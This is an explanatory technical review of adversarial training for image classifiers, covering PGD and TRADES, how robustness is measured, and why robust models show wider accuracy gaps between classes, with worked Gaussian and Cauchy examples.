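# Side effects of adversarial training on fairness, calibration, privacy and distribution shift

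## What does adversarial training do, and how are its side effects measured?

Adversarial training is a method of making machine-learning classifiers resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in their inputs. Someone who knows how a neural network labels images can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network's label changes from, say, "cat" to "frog". Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. In adversarial training, developers generate these examples throughout training and train the network to label them correctly.

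Adversarial training is partly effective, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. It also has unintended effects on how evenly the classifier performs across classes, how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, how much it reveals about its training images, and how well its accuracy holds up on test images from a different source. Researchers disagree about the size of several of these effects and sometimes about their direction, partly because their studies make different comparisons.

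### The training procedure

An attacker needs a limit, because unlimited changes can turn any image into any other. The usual limit is a radius measured in a norm, which is a way to measure the size of a change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an l-infinity radius of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 levels. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, used an l-infinity radius of 8/255 and an l2 radius of 0.5 for small images, and an l-infinity radius of 4/255 for larger ones.

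These limits permit different attacks. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and shifting each by 8/255 gives a change with an l2 length of about 1.74, far outside the l2 limit. An attacker limited to an l2 radius of 0.5 could instead move a single value by half its range. A side effect that appears after training in one norm may therefore be absent after training in the other.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

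$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, S the set of permitted changes and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner step looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

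Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The program draws a batch of training images and adds a small random change to each, within the radius. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows for every value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves every value a fixed distance in the harmful direction and cuts back any value that has left the permitted range:

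$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π cuts values back to the allowed range. Suppose a pixel value is 120 and the radius is 8 levels, so the value can range from 112 to 128. The random start puts it at 123. If the gradient keeps the same sign, steps of 2 take it to 125 and 127, and the next one stops at 128. After several steps, the program holds the perturbed images fixed, computes the gradient of the loss on them with respect to the weights, and updates the weights as in ordinary training.

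That last step needs justification, because the worst perturbation shifts whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is smooth and the inner problem is solved exactly, the gradient at the worst perturbation points downhill for the outer problem. Real networks meet neither condition, so Mądry and colleagues relied on what they observed. The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD 100,000 times around single images, the runs ended at very similar loss values. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that PGD seldom misses a much worse perturbation that another gradient method would find. Later attacks did find some such perturbations.

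For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they used seven steps of 2 levels within a radius of 8. After ordinary training, their wide network labelled 95.2% of unmodified test images correctly (clean accuracy). After adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and it labelled 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack.

### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

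The eight points of lost clean accuracy raise the question of whether robustness and accuracy must conflict. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the problem in two. Robust error, the chance that some permitted change leads to a wrong label, equals standard error plus boundary error:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} = R_{\mathrm{nat}} + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$$

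Standard error is the chance that the classifier mislabels an unmodified input. Boundary error is the chance that it labels the input correctly but the input lies within the attacker's radius of the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes.

Their toy example shows how minimising standard error can conflict with minimising robust error. Points lie on a line, and their labels alternate in stripes exactly as wide as the attacker's radius. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no standard errors, but an attacker can push every point into the neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, and no attack can increase its error. Minimising robust error therefore favours the second classifier. Photographs are not striped like this, and the example proves only that a conflict is possible.

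The training method that follows from the split, TRADES, puts a separate term on each part:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),\, y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x),\, f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs on a clean image and its perturbed version x′, without using the label. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between them. On CIFAR-10, with the small network ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured the following accuracies: at a weight of 0.1, 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust; at a weight of 1, 87.0% and 44.7%; and at a weight of 5, 81.7% and 50.6%. On the much easier handwritten digits of MNIST, clean accuracy changed by only a quarter of a percentage point over the same range. Models trained with TRADES can therefore be quite different from one another, and a side effect measured at one weight may not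 be the same size at another.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack, depends on the attack. Each attack gives only an upper bound, because a stronger one may fool the model on more images. The larger TRADES model that Zhang and colleagues trained at a weight of 6 has a clean accuracy of 84.92%. At a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255), they measured its robust accuracy as 81.58% under the L-BFGS attack, 61.38% under DeepFool and 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD. The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues lists its robust accuracy as 53.08%.

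That lowest figure comes from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* so that researchers would no longer have to tune an attack for each new defence. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models.

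Many of the inflated figures came from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from one major conference and found that seven relied on a form of it. Some used operations with no gradient, some behaved randomly at test time, and some used computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded.

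Masking can also result from the scale of a network's scores alone. A network produces a raw score for each class, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged but pushes the top probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD failed, but dividing the scores by a constant made the attack effective again. One of the two losses in AutoAttack is a ratio of score differences, which such rescaling cannot affect.

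Gradient-based attacks use more information than gradient-free ones and should do better, as *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes in its list of checks. If a gradient-free attack does better instead, something is probably masking the gradients. AutoAttack flags a model when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. One flagged model had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues then lowered it to 7.4% by restarting Square Attack 30 times. The model had hardly any robustness, so it would have been a poor choice for studying the side effects of robustness.

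Robust accuracy also differs greatly between training and test images, a difference called the robust generalisation gap. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), a wide network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly even under attack, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images, a gap of about 50 points. The gap on MNIST was small.

Longer training makes matters worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust test error at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then a climb to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, matched the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES, which itself depended on early stopping. What had looked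 like the advantage of a better algorithm was mostly a difference in when people stopped. (Rice and colleagues chose the best point by looking at the test set, so the 43.2% is a little flattering.)

### What a claim of a side effect requires

Isolating the effect of adversarial training requires comparing the robust model with a standard model, trained in the ordinary way, that matches it in everything else, including architecture. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could collapse into predicting one class for every image, although the same networks learned well under ordinary training. Findings about small networks may therefore not apply to large ones, and comparing models of different sizes mixes the effect of adversarial training with the effect of size.

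The gap in clean test error between standard and adversarially trained models also depends on the amount of training data. The experiments in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) used subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, and the gap shrank as the subsets grew. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that in some simple statistical models, more data can widen the gap before it begins to narrow. With real photographs the evidence favours shrinking, but researchers comparing models trained on different amounts of data can't correct for the difference by assuming which way it moves the gap.

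Training budgets are awkward to match because "equal" can mean the same number of passes through the data or the same amount of computation. With a seven-step attack, each update needs seven gradient computations for the images and one for the weights, while ordinary training needs only one in total. Adversarial training therefore uses much more computation for the same number of passes. Most comparisons match the number of passes, which seems reasonable, but the results of Rice and colleagues mean that they also need to state when training stopped.

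An invented example shows how the choice of baseline can reverse the measured effect of adversarial training, even when the robust model stays the same. One team adversarially trains a large network on CIFAR-10 plus half a million extra images. On clean test images, its accuracy is 96% on the best class and 82% on the worst, a gap of 14 points. The team compares it with a small standard network, trained briefly on CIFAR-10 alone, whose class accuracies range from 93% down to 73%, a gap of 20 points. It reports that adversarial training makes accuracy more even across classes. A second team trains the same large network in the ordinary way, on the same images and for as many passes, and measures 98% and 92%. Compared with this baseline, adversarial training widened the gap from 6 points to 14.

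Measurements of side effects should also state whether the inputs were clean or attacked. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 with both standard and adversarial training, and reported errors on clean and attacked images separately. Under attack at 8/255, the standard model misclassified every image in every class. Its class gap was therefore zero, which a reader could mistake for a point in favour of standard training.

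### The RobustBench collection

Most studies of side effects measure one property in a handful of models. The 2021 analysis by Croce and colleagues measured many properties across a shared collection, the RobustBench Model Zoo. By then the Zoo held 39 CIFAR-10 models trained for l-infinity robustness and 17 listed under l2, nearly all from published papers. The benchmark admits only models with usable gradients, no randomness at prediction time and no optimisation loop inside the prediction, because defences that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without being robust.

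To measure class gaps, the team computed clean and robust accuracy for each class, then divided the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes by its average. They used a shortened attack that came within half a point of the full AutoAttack on average. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, they sorted predictions into 15 confidence bands and computed the expected calibration error, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, before and after dividing the model's scores by a single fitted number.

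To measure privacy, they ran a membership inference attack, which guesses whether an image was in the training set. The attack used the model's confidence in the correct label on clean and adversarial versions of the images. They compared it with a cruder guess based only on whether the model's predicted label was correct. For distribution shift, they measured accuracy on artificially corrupted images, a newly gathered CIFAR-10 test set and images from another source, then repeated the measurements under adversarial attack.

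The analysis's weak point is its comparison model. The CIFAR-10 collection has a single standard model, a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy, while the robust models range from ResNet-18 to networks several times deeper than the standard one. Ten of the fourteen most robust entries on the l-infinity leaderboard used extra training data, and some entries listed as using none were trained on synthetic images. The analysis is reliable evidence of how properties vary among robust models as people build them, but much less reliable evidence of what adversarial training did to any one of them. The smaller matched experiments are better evidence of that effect.

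Both kinds of study draw on a narrow set of tasks. Most of the evidence on side effects concerns image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has images as small as CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes, and ImageNet is a far larger set of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Coverage of the three is uneven. The Zoo had 39 l-infinity models for CIFAR-10, 14 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet.

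## How unequally does adversarial training protect different classes?

Adversarial training protects some classes far better than others, even when every class has the same number of training images. Xu and colleagues found this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. According to their abstract, the PGD-trained model had 93% clean accuracy and 67% robust accuracy at 8/255 on "automobile", but only 65% and 17% on "cat". Their detailed results differ from these figures by about a percentage point. The table compares this model with their standard model on the classes where the standard model did worst (cats and dogs) and best (cars and ships).

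| Accuracy (%) | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, standard model | 88.7 | 90.0 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Clean, robust model | 65.2 | 73.1 | 93.9 | 93.6 |
| Change in clean accuracy | −23.5 | −16.9 | −4.3 | −2.9 |
| Under attack, standard model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Under attack, robust model | 17.3 | 33.6 | 65.7 | 59.2 |

The cat class lost more than five times as much clean accuracy as the car class and gained about a quarter as much robust accuracy. Across all ten classes, the gap in clean accuracy between the best and worst classes widened from 9.5 to 28.7 points. The gap in robust accuracy was 48.4 points.

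A larger network, WRN-28, helped with the clean gap, which was 21.3 points after adversarial training, but the robust gap was still 47.9 points. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the standard model made the most errors on the digits 8 and 3. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy most on these two digits, which also had the lowest robust accuracy. The robust model withstood the attack on 61% of the 1s and 26% of the 8s.

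Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern after training against l2 attacks of radius 0.5, and again with randomised smoothing, a certified method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Smoothing doesn't train on adversarial examples, so the unevenness is not limited to PGD.

Worst-class accuracy also depends on how training balances clean and robust accuracy. In one experiment, raising the TRADES weight from 1 to 6 increased worst-class robust accuracy from 15.3% to 22.4% but reduced worst-class clean accuracy from 68.8% to 60.9%.

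### Standard models are uneven too

The accuracy gap between classes exists before adversarial training, which makes it about three times as large. The standard model's gap of 9.5 points is not negligible, though Xu and colleagues described it that way. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) emphasized this gap more in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. Their standard ResNet-56 averaged 92.9% on CIFAR-10, with the worst class about 9 points below the average. After adversarial training, the average clean accuracy was 78.9% and the worst class was about 30 points below it. These results agree well with Xu and colleagues' measurements.

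The weak classes also stay much the same from model to model. Benz and colleagues measured how far each class's accuracy was from the average, then compared models by cosine similarity, where 1 means an identical pattern. Across architectures, the similarity was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay made almost no difference. This suggests that the weaknesses come from the images and that adversarial training mostly amplifies them.

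It is harder to tell how much of the amplification is specific to adversarial training. In the results of Xu's team, the error rate on clean images rose from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, a factor of 3.1, and from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars, a factor of 3.4. The increase for cats was much larger in percentage points but slightly smaller relative to the original error, so any change that tripled every class's errors would have widened the gap by about as much. Xu and colleagues raised this possibility and responded with a theoretical model in which adversarial training hurts the harder class even when average accuracy barely falls. A direct experimental test would compare the robust model with a standard model whose average accuracy is equally low, for example one trained on fewer images.

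Under attack at 8/255, the standard model has no class gap only because its accuracy is zero on every class. The differences reappear under a weaker attack. In one experiment by Benz and colleagues, a standard ResNet-56 with 93.7% clean accuracy still classified 59.5% of adversarial examples correctly, so the attack must have been weak. Cats again had the lowest accuracy.

Without adversarial training, every class had zero robust accuracy, so adversarial training could not reduce it for any class. The complaint about robustness is therefore that some classes gained more than others. But adversarial training did lower clean accuracy on cats, and I expect most people would find that harder to accept.

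### Distance to the boundary, and groups of people

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on choosing one radius. For a group of inputs P, they take the share that the model labels correctly and that lie farther than a distance τ from the decision boundary:

$$\hat{I}_P(\tau) = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in P : d(x) > \tau,\ \hat{y} = y\}|}{|P|}$$

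Here d(x) is the distance from input x to the nearest boundary and ŷ is the predicted label. The formula gives clean accuracy at τ = 0 (ignoring inputs exactly on the boundary) and robust accuracy at the attacker's radius. Plotting it for every τ shows how quickly each group's accuracy falls as τ grows. Two classes that both reach zero by 8/255 may have very different curves at smaller τ.

Nobody can compute d(x) exactly for a large network, so Nanda and colleagues used successful attacks to find an upper bound on this distance and randomised smoothing to find a lower bound. They then compared the area under one group's curve with the area under the curve for everyone else.

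Robustness can also differ between groups that are not the classes a model predicts. Nanda and colleagues also studied two collections of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace, and divided them by attributes such as race and gender. In almost all cases, across these and the ordinary image sets, they found that some subgroups were less robust than others. They illustrate this with a single pair of photographs given to an age classifier. An l2 change of 0.5 altered the prediction for a Black woman, but a change of the same size did not alter it for a white man. They also warn that guessing age from faces is itself a flawed task.

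The study examined whether such differences exist, not whether adversarial training causes them. It is a good reason to check for differences between demographic groups in any robust face classifier, but showing that adversarial training widens those differences would require a matched comparison like the one on cats and cars.

### The same classes lose, but the attack changes the gap

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, measured robust accuracy by class on six datasets. On MNIST, where overall robust accuracy was above 95%, the largest gap between classes was 6 points. The largest gaps reached 40 to 50 points on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10), and 80 points on ImageNet. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they plotted only 12 randomly chosen classes, so the full range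 could be wider.

They also tested four training methods against five attacks on CIFAR-10. In all 20 combinations, cats were the weakest class and cars the strongest. The gap between them ranged from 19 points under perturbations transferred from another network to 51 points for TRADES under PGD. Most of the confusion was between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, with each mistaken for the other.

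The choice of attack can change which training method looks fairer. Tian and colleagues modified PGD by rescaling the model's confidence before computing the gradient. They tried this on MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives special treatment to misclassified examples. Average robust accuracy fell from 58.2% under ordinary PGD to 54.3% under the modified attack, while accuracy fell more sharply on cats (from 35.4% to 26.3%) and deer (from 37.7% to 27.5%). MART had a smaller variance between classes than TRADES under ordinary PGD (235 against 264), but a larger one under the modified attack (311 against 292).

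Croce and colleagues also singled out MART, after measuring class-wise robustness across the RobustBench models with a stronger attack than ordinary PGD. It had noticeably more disparity between classes than other methods with similar robust accuracy, around 57%. They also found that, although clean and robust accuracy usually rise and fall together across classes, deer did much worse under l-infinity attacks, but not l2 attacks, than their clean accuracy would suggest. Similarly, the l-infinity model from Xu's team was more accurate on deer than on dogs or birds when the images were clean, but less accurate on deer than on either under attack. A class can therefore be among the weakest under attack without being among the weakest on clean images, and which class this happens to may depend on the norm.

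### Do the gaps shrink as models become more robust?

The answer depends on the measure. Three are common:

- Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the class where the model does worst.
- Worst-10% accuracy is the average over the lowest-scoring tenth of the classes. That means ten classes on CIFAR-100, but only one on CIFAR-10, where it is the same as worst-class accuracy.
- Normalised standard deviation, also called relative standard deviation, is the standard deviation of the class accuracies divided by their mean.

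The robust ResNet-18 from Xu's team has a mean robust accuracy of 44.7% across classes, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points, or 0.35 when divided by the mean.

Croce and colleagues found that the normalised standard deviation falls as average robust accuracy rises, in a strong linear trend, for both l-infinity and l2 models. They concluded that making models more robust reduces the disparity between classes. But part of the fall comes from dividing by a larger mean. Suppose one model has robust accuracies of 60% and 20% on two classes, and a better one has 80% and 40%. The weaker class's accuracy doubles and the normalised standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.33, but the gap between the classes is still 40 points.

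This trend is among robust models only, so it doesn't contradict the finding that adversarial training widens clean gaps. A standard model that scores zero on every class can't be included, because its normalised value would be zero divided by zero.

### How much of a class gap is noise?

Class-level figures rest on far fewer images than overall accuracy. If a model's true accuracy on a class is p and the test set has n images of it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

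$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the standard error at 17% accuracy is about 1.2 points, and a 95% interval extends about 2.3 points either way. The 48-point gap between cars and cats is far too large to be sampling noise. An improvement of one or two points in worst-class accuracy could easily be noise, especially because retraining the same model from a different random start adds variation that this standard error doesn't include.

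CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so a class accuracy of 20% has a standard error of 4 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either way. The usual ImageNet test set has 50 images per class, which raises the standard error to 5.7 points at the same accuracy.

Noise also makes the measured minimum too low on average, because the class with the lowest measured accuracy is often both weak and unlucky in its test images. If a model had a true robust accuracy of exactly 20% on each of 100 classes, and each class had 100 independent test images, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 11% and the highest about 30%. The measured gap between classes would be nearly 20 points, even though the true gap is zero.

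Averaging over the worst ten classes reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. It is better to pick the weakest class on one half of the test images and measure it on the other half. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen class, although another class may actually be weaker. The problem is small on CIFAR-10, because cats score 8 points below deer, the next-worst class.

### Auditing classes without attacks

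Strong attacks are slow. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, proposed an audit that only runs images through the model. It builds on an earlier method, the GREAT Score, which uses images from a generative model. For each image x with correct label y, it takes the model's confidence in y, subtracts its highest confidence in any other class, and replaces a negative result with zero:

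$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\cdot\max\Big\{\sigma(f(x))_y - \max_{j\neq y}\sigma(f(x))_j,\ 0\Big\}$$

Here f(x) denotes the model's raw scores, and σ converts them into confidences. The method treats g(x) as a lower bound on the l2 change needed to alter the prediction. Shah and colleagues average g(x) within each class, then compute a Gini coefficient and the gap between the best and worst classes. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all classes score the same and approaches 1 as inequality grows.

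They applied this to 17 CIFAR-10 models and 5 ImageNet models from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, the weakest class was cat for 13 models and dog for the other four, broadly in line with the attack-based studies. They also reported that models with higher overall scores have larger class gaps. In their detailed results, however, the Gini coefficient, which measures relative inequality, tends to fall as the overall score rises, which mostly resolves the apparent conflict with Croce and colleagues' findings. On ImageNet, the absolute gap between the best and worst class grew from 1.13 for the lowest-scoring model to 1.23 for the highest, while the Gini coefficient fell from 0.45 to 0.30.

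The more serious problem is that g(x) measures confidence, so rescaling the raw scores changes it without changing the predicted labels or the decision boundary. With the usual softmax formula, multiplying the scores by a large enough constant pushes g(x) towards its maximum of about 1.25 for every correctly classified image, however close that image is to the boundary. g(x) therefore does not seem to be a guaranteed safe distance for the network itself.

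Two CIFAR-10 models with nearly equal robust accuracy on RobustBench, 73.7% and 72.9%, had overall scores of 0.105 and 0.488. Their class gaps were 0.11 and 0.43, the smallest and largest in the collection. The model with the smallest gap looks fairest mainly because all its confidence margins are small.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when a model's confidence is poorly calibrated, and that the generated images must resemble the real data. Adjusting the confidence scale to match the models' clean accuracies raises the rank correlation with RobustBench on CIFAR-10 from 0.66 to 0.87, but they calculate the class gaps from the unadjusted scores. With 1,000 images per class, their bound on sampling error means each class score can be off by 0.069 and the gap between two classes by twice that, which is more than the whole gap of the model they rank as most even. The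 method can identify, with little compute, which classes to test with a proper attack, but I wouldn't use it to compare how fair two models are.

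## Why do the harder and rarer classes lose most?

Researchers have explained the class gap with two models simple enough to solve exactly. Both have two classes, bell-shaped (Gaussian) data and a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. One class loses more in the first model because its examples are more spread out, and in the second because it has fewer examples. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so only the first explanation could apply to its cat class.

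### A spread-out class beside a compact one

Xu and colleagues centred two equally frequent classes at +η and −η on every feature and gave the positive class a larger standard deviation. This wider class is harder even for ordinary training, because more of its points fall on the other side of zero.

In one dimension, an attacker with radius ε does the most damage by pushing every positive point down by ε and every negative point up by ε. Minimising robust error is therefore the same as minimising ordinary error on two classes with the same spreads but with centres moved to +(η − ε) and −(η − ε).

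Suppose the centres are at +1 and −1, the standard deviations are 2 and 1, and the radius is 0.5. The best threshold t lies where the two bell curves have equal height. With centres at +c and −c, that condition becomes

$$3t^2 + 10ct + 3c^2 = 8\ln 2$$

Ordinary training has c = 1, which gives a threshold of about 0.24. Once the attacker pushes the classes together, the narrow class's curve is about one and a half times as high as the wide class's at that threshold. Raising the threshold then classifies more narrow-class points correctly than it misclassifies wide-class points, until the curves are equally high again at about 0.68.

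The table shows the effect of other radii. Its figures are calculated from the formulas of Xu and colleagues, not taken from the results in their paper.

| Training radius | Threshold | Clean error, wide class (%) | Clean error, narrow class (%) | Average clean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.24 | 35.2 | 10.8 | 23.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 38.9 | 7.5 | 23.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 43.7 | 4.6 | 24.2 |
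| 0.75 | 0.98 | 49.7 | 2.4 | 26.0 |

At a radius of 0.5, the average error has risen by just over a point, but the gap between the classes has grown from 24 points to 39. Xu and colleagues saw the boundary move the same way when they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on simulated two-dimensional data.

The wide class also becomes less robust. Under attack at radius 0.5, its error rises from 45% with the ordinary threshold to 54% with the robust one, while the narrow class's error falls from 23% to 12%. In real networks, by contrast, adversarial training raised robust accuracy on every CIFAR-10 class, including cats.

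### When both classes lose clean accuracy

The model also differs from real networks on clean data. Its narrow class improves, whereas every class got worse on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by adding many weak features, whose centres lie closer to zero than the attacker's radius. Ordinary training uses these features because together they are very informative. An attacker can reverse each of them, so the best robust classifier ignores them all. With enough weak features, both classes lose clean accuracy, and the wide class loses more.

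The worked example shows how this happens if we add 128 weak features with centres at ±0.25. The standard classifier then misclassifies only 3.0% of the wide class and 1.3% of the narrow one. The robust classifier does not use the weak features, so its error rates return to the earlier 43.7% and 4.6%.

Discarding the weak features while keeping the ordinary threshold of 0.24 widens the class gap from under 2 points to 24, and moving the threshold to 0.68 then widens it to 39. Any classifier that lost the same information would show the first increase. Only the second comes from shifting the boundary against the wide class. In this example, more than half of the growth in the gap is therefore a by-product of lower accuracy, though the share would differ with other numbers.

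### A common class beside a rare one

*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) analyzes two classes with equal spreads, one of which is R times as frequent as the other. Ordinary training already places the boundary nearer the rare class, because mistakes on that class add less to the total error.

Their worked example has m strong features with centres at ±η and n weak features with centres at ±γ, where γ < ε < η. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the rare class's clean error is

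$$\text{standard: } \Phi\!\left(-D + \frac{\ln R}{2D}\right), \qquad \text{robust: } \Phi\!\left(-D_s + \frac{\ln R}{2D_a}\right)$$

with

$$D = \sqrt{m\eta^2 + n\gamma^2}, \qquad D_s = \eta\sqrt{m}, \qquad D_a = (\eta - \varepsilon)\sqrt{m}$$

The ln R term changes sign for the common class. D is the distance from each class's centre to the midpoint between the two centres, D_s is the same distance using only the strong features, and D_a is what remains of D_s after the attack.

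Robust training shrinks the first term from D to D_s because the classifier changes direction and stops using the weak features. This lowers accuracy on both classes, even when they are equally frequent. Robust training also increases the second term, which measures how far the boundary shifts towards the rare class, because D_a is smaller than D. Hu and colleagues call this second effect a reduction in norm because the weight vector that solves their equations gets shorter.

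Adversarial training makes a classifier favor the common class more because class frequency matters more when the other evidence is weak. A point's position almost determines its label when two classes are far apart, but it is weak evidence when an attacker can make the classes look close together. The classifier then makes fewer mistakes by guessing the common class.

Hu and colleagues set m = 4, n = 48, η = 1, ε = 0.75, γ = 0.5 and R = e², or about 7.4. Then D is 4, D_s is 2 and D_a is only 0.5. The formulas give these clean errors:

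| Clean error (%) | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| Equal frequencies, standard classifier | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Equal frequencies, robust classifier | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| R = e², standard classifier | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| R = e², robust classifier | 50 | 0.003 |

The change of direction alone lowers accuracy on each class by about 2 points. When the classes are unequally frequent, the robust boundary passes through the centre of the rare class, so the classifier mislabels half of that class.

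Under attacks of radius 0.75, the standard classifier mislabels 93% of the rare class and 84% of the common class. The robust classifier mislabels less than 1% of the common class but still 93% of the rare one. Adversarial training therefore halves clean accuracy on the rare class without improving its robustness.

The numbers are extreme because the radius is three quarters of the distance from a strong feature's centre to zero. But Hu and colleagues proved that the direction of the effect is general for Gaussian classes with equal spreads. Whenever R exceeds 1, the optimal robust classifier has a larger clean class gap than the optimal standard one. The difference between the two gaps grows with R at least until the rare class's error reaches 50%.

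The loss shared by both classes occurs in fewer settings. If the features are independent with equal variances and the attack is limited in l2 norm, the classifier's best direction doesn't change, and balanced classes lose no clean accuracy.

The same equations describe linear regression with a penalty on large weights, where a larger attack radius corresponds to a heavier penalty. For l-infinity attacks, the penalty is on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which can make the weights of weak features exactly zero.

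### Heavy tails change the prediction

Gaussian data contain few extreme values. Hu and colleagues also studied heavier-tailed distributions, particularly the Cauchy, in which values far from the centre are much more common. With these distributions, robustness still usually lowers clean accuracy in balanced data, but its effect on the gap between classes can disappear or reverse.

If one class is common enough relative to the distance between the centres, the standard and robust classifiers both give every point the common label. The rare class then has zero accuracy, so adversarial training can't make it worse. If the centres are far enough apart, adversarial training helps the rare class and narrows the gap.

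Adversarial training can instead favor the rare class. In a small calculation, two Cauchy classes of unit scale are centered at +5 and −5, and the positive class is a quarter as frequent as the negative class. Training against perturbations of radius 1 lowers the rare class's clean error from 9.5% to 8.7% and raises the common class's from 4.7% to 4.9%.

This happens because the boundary's position depends on the distribution. As the centres move closer together, the boundary's offset from the midpoint grows for Gaussian classes but shrinks for well-separated Cauchy classes, where it is roughly proportional to the distance between the centres.

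Hu and colleagues tested these predictions on three two-class problems, using class-size ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10 and averaging over five training runs. They used linear classifiers for simulated Gaussian data and for the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and a two-layer network for CIFAR-10 cats and dogs. Adversarial training widened the clean gap on all three problems whenever the classes were unequal in size. On the Gaussian data and the digits, it widened the gap more at higher ratios, as the theory predicts.

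On cats and dogs, the extra gap fell almost to zero at ratios of 5 and 10. The standard classifier was already getting nearly every rare-class image wrong, much as in the Cauchy case. Hu and colleagues suspect that heavier tails are the cause. They found that the CIFAR-10 images are more scattered than the digits, and they ran further experiments to rule out too little data or too small a network. I find this plausible but not settled, since other differences between photographs and digits could also make a classifier misclassify nearly all of the rare class.

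### A larger radius widens the gap

Both Gaussian models predict that training against a larger radius increases the class gap. Ma, Wang and Liu tested this in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* by training networks on CIFAR-10 with radii of 4, 8, 12 and 16/255. For ResNet-18 under a 20-step PGD attack at 16/255, average robust accuracy rose from 3.5% at the smallest training radius to 22.5% at the largest, while its standard deviation across classes rose from about 3 points to 11.

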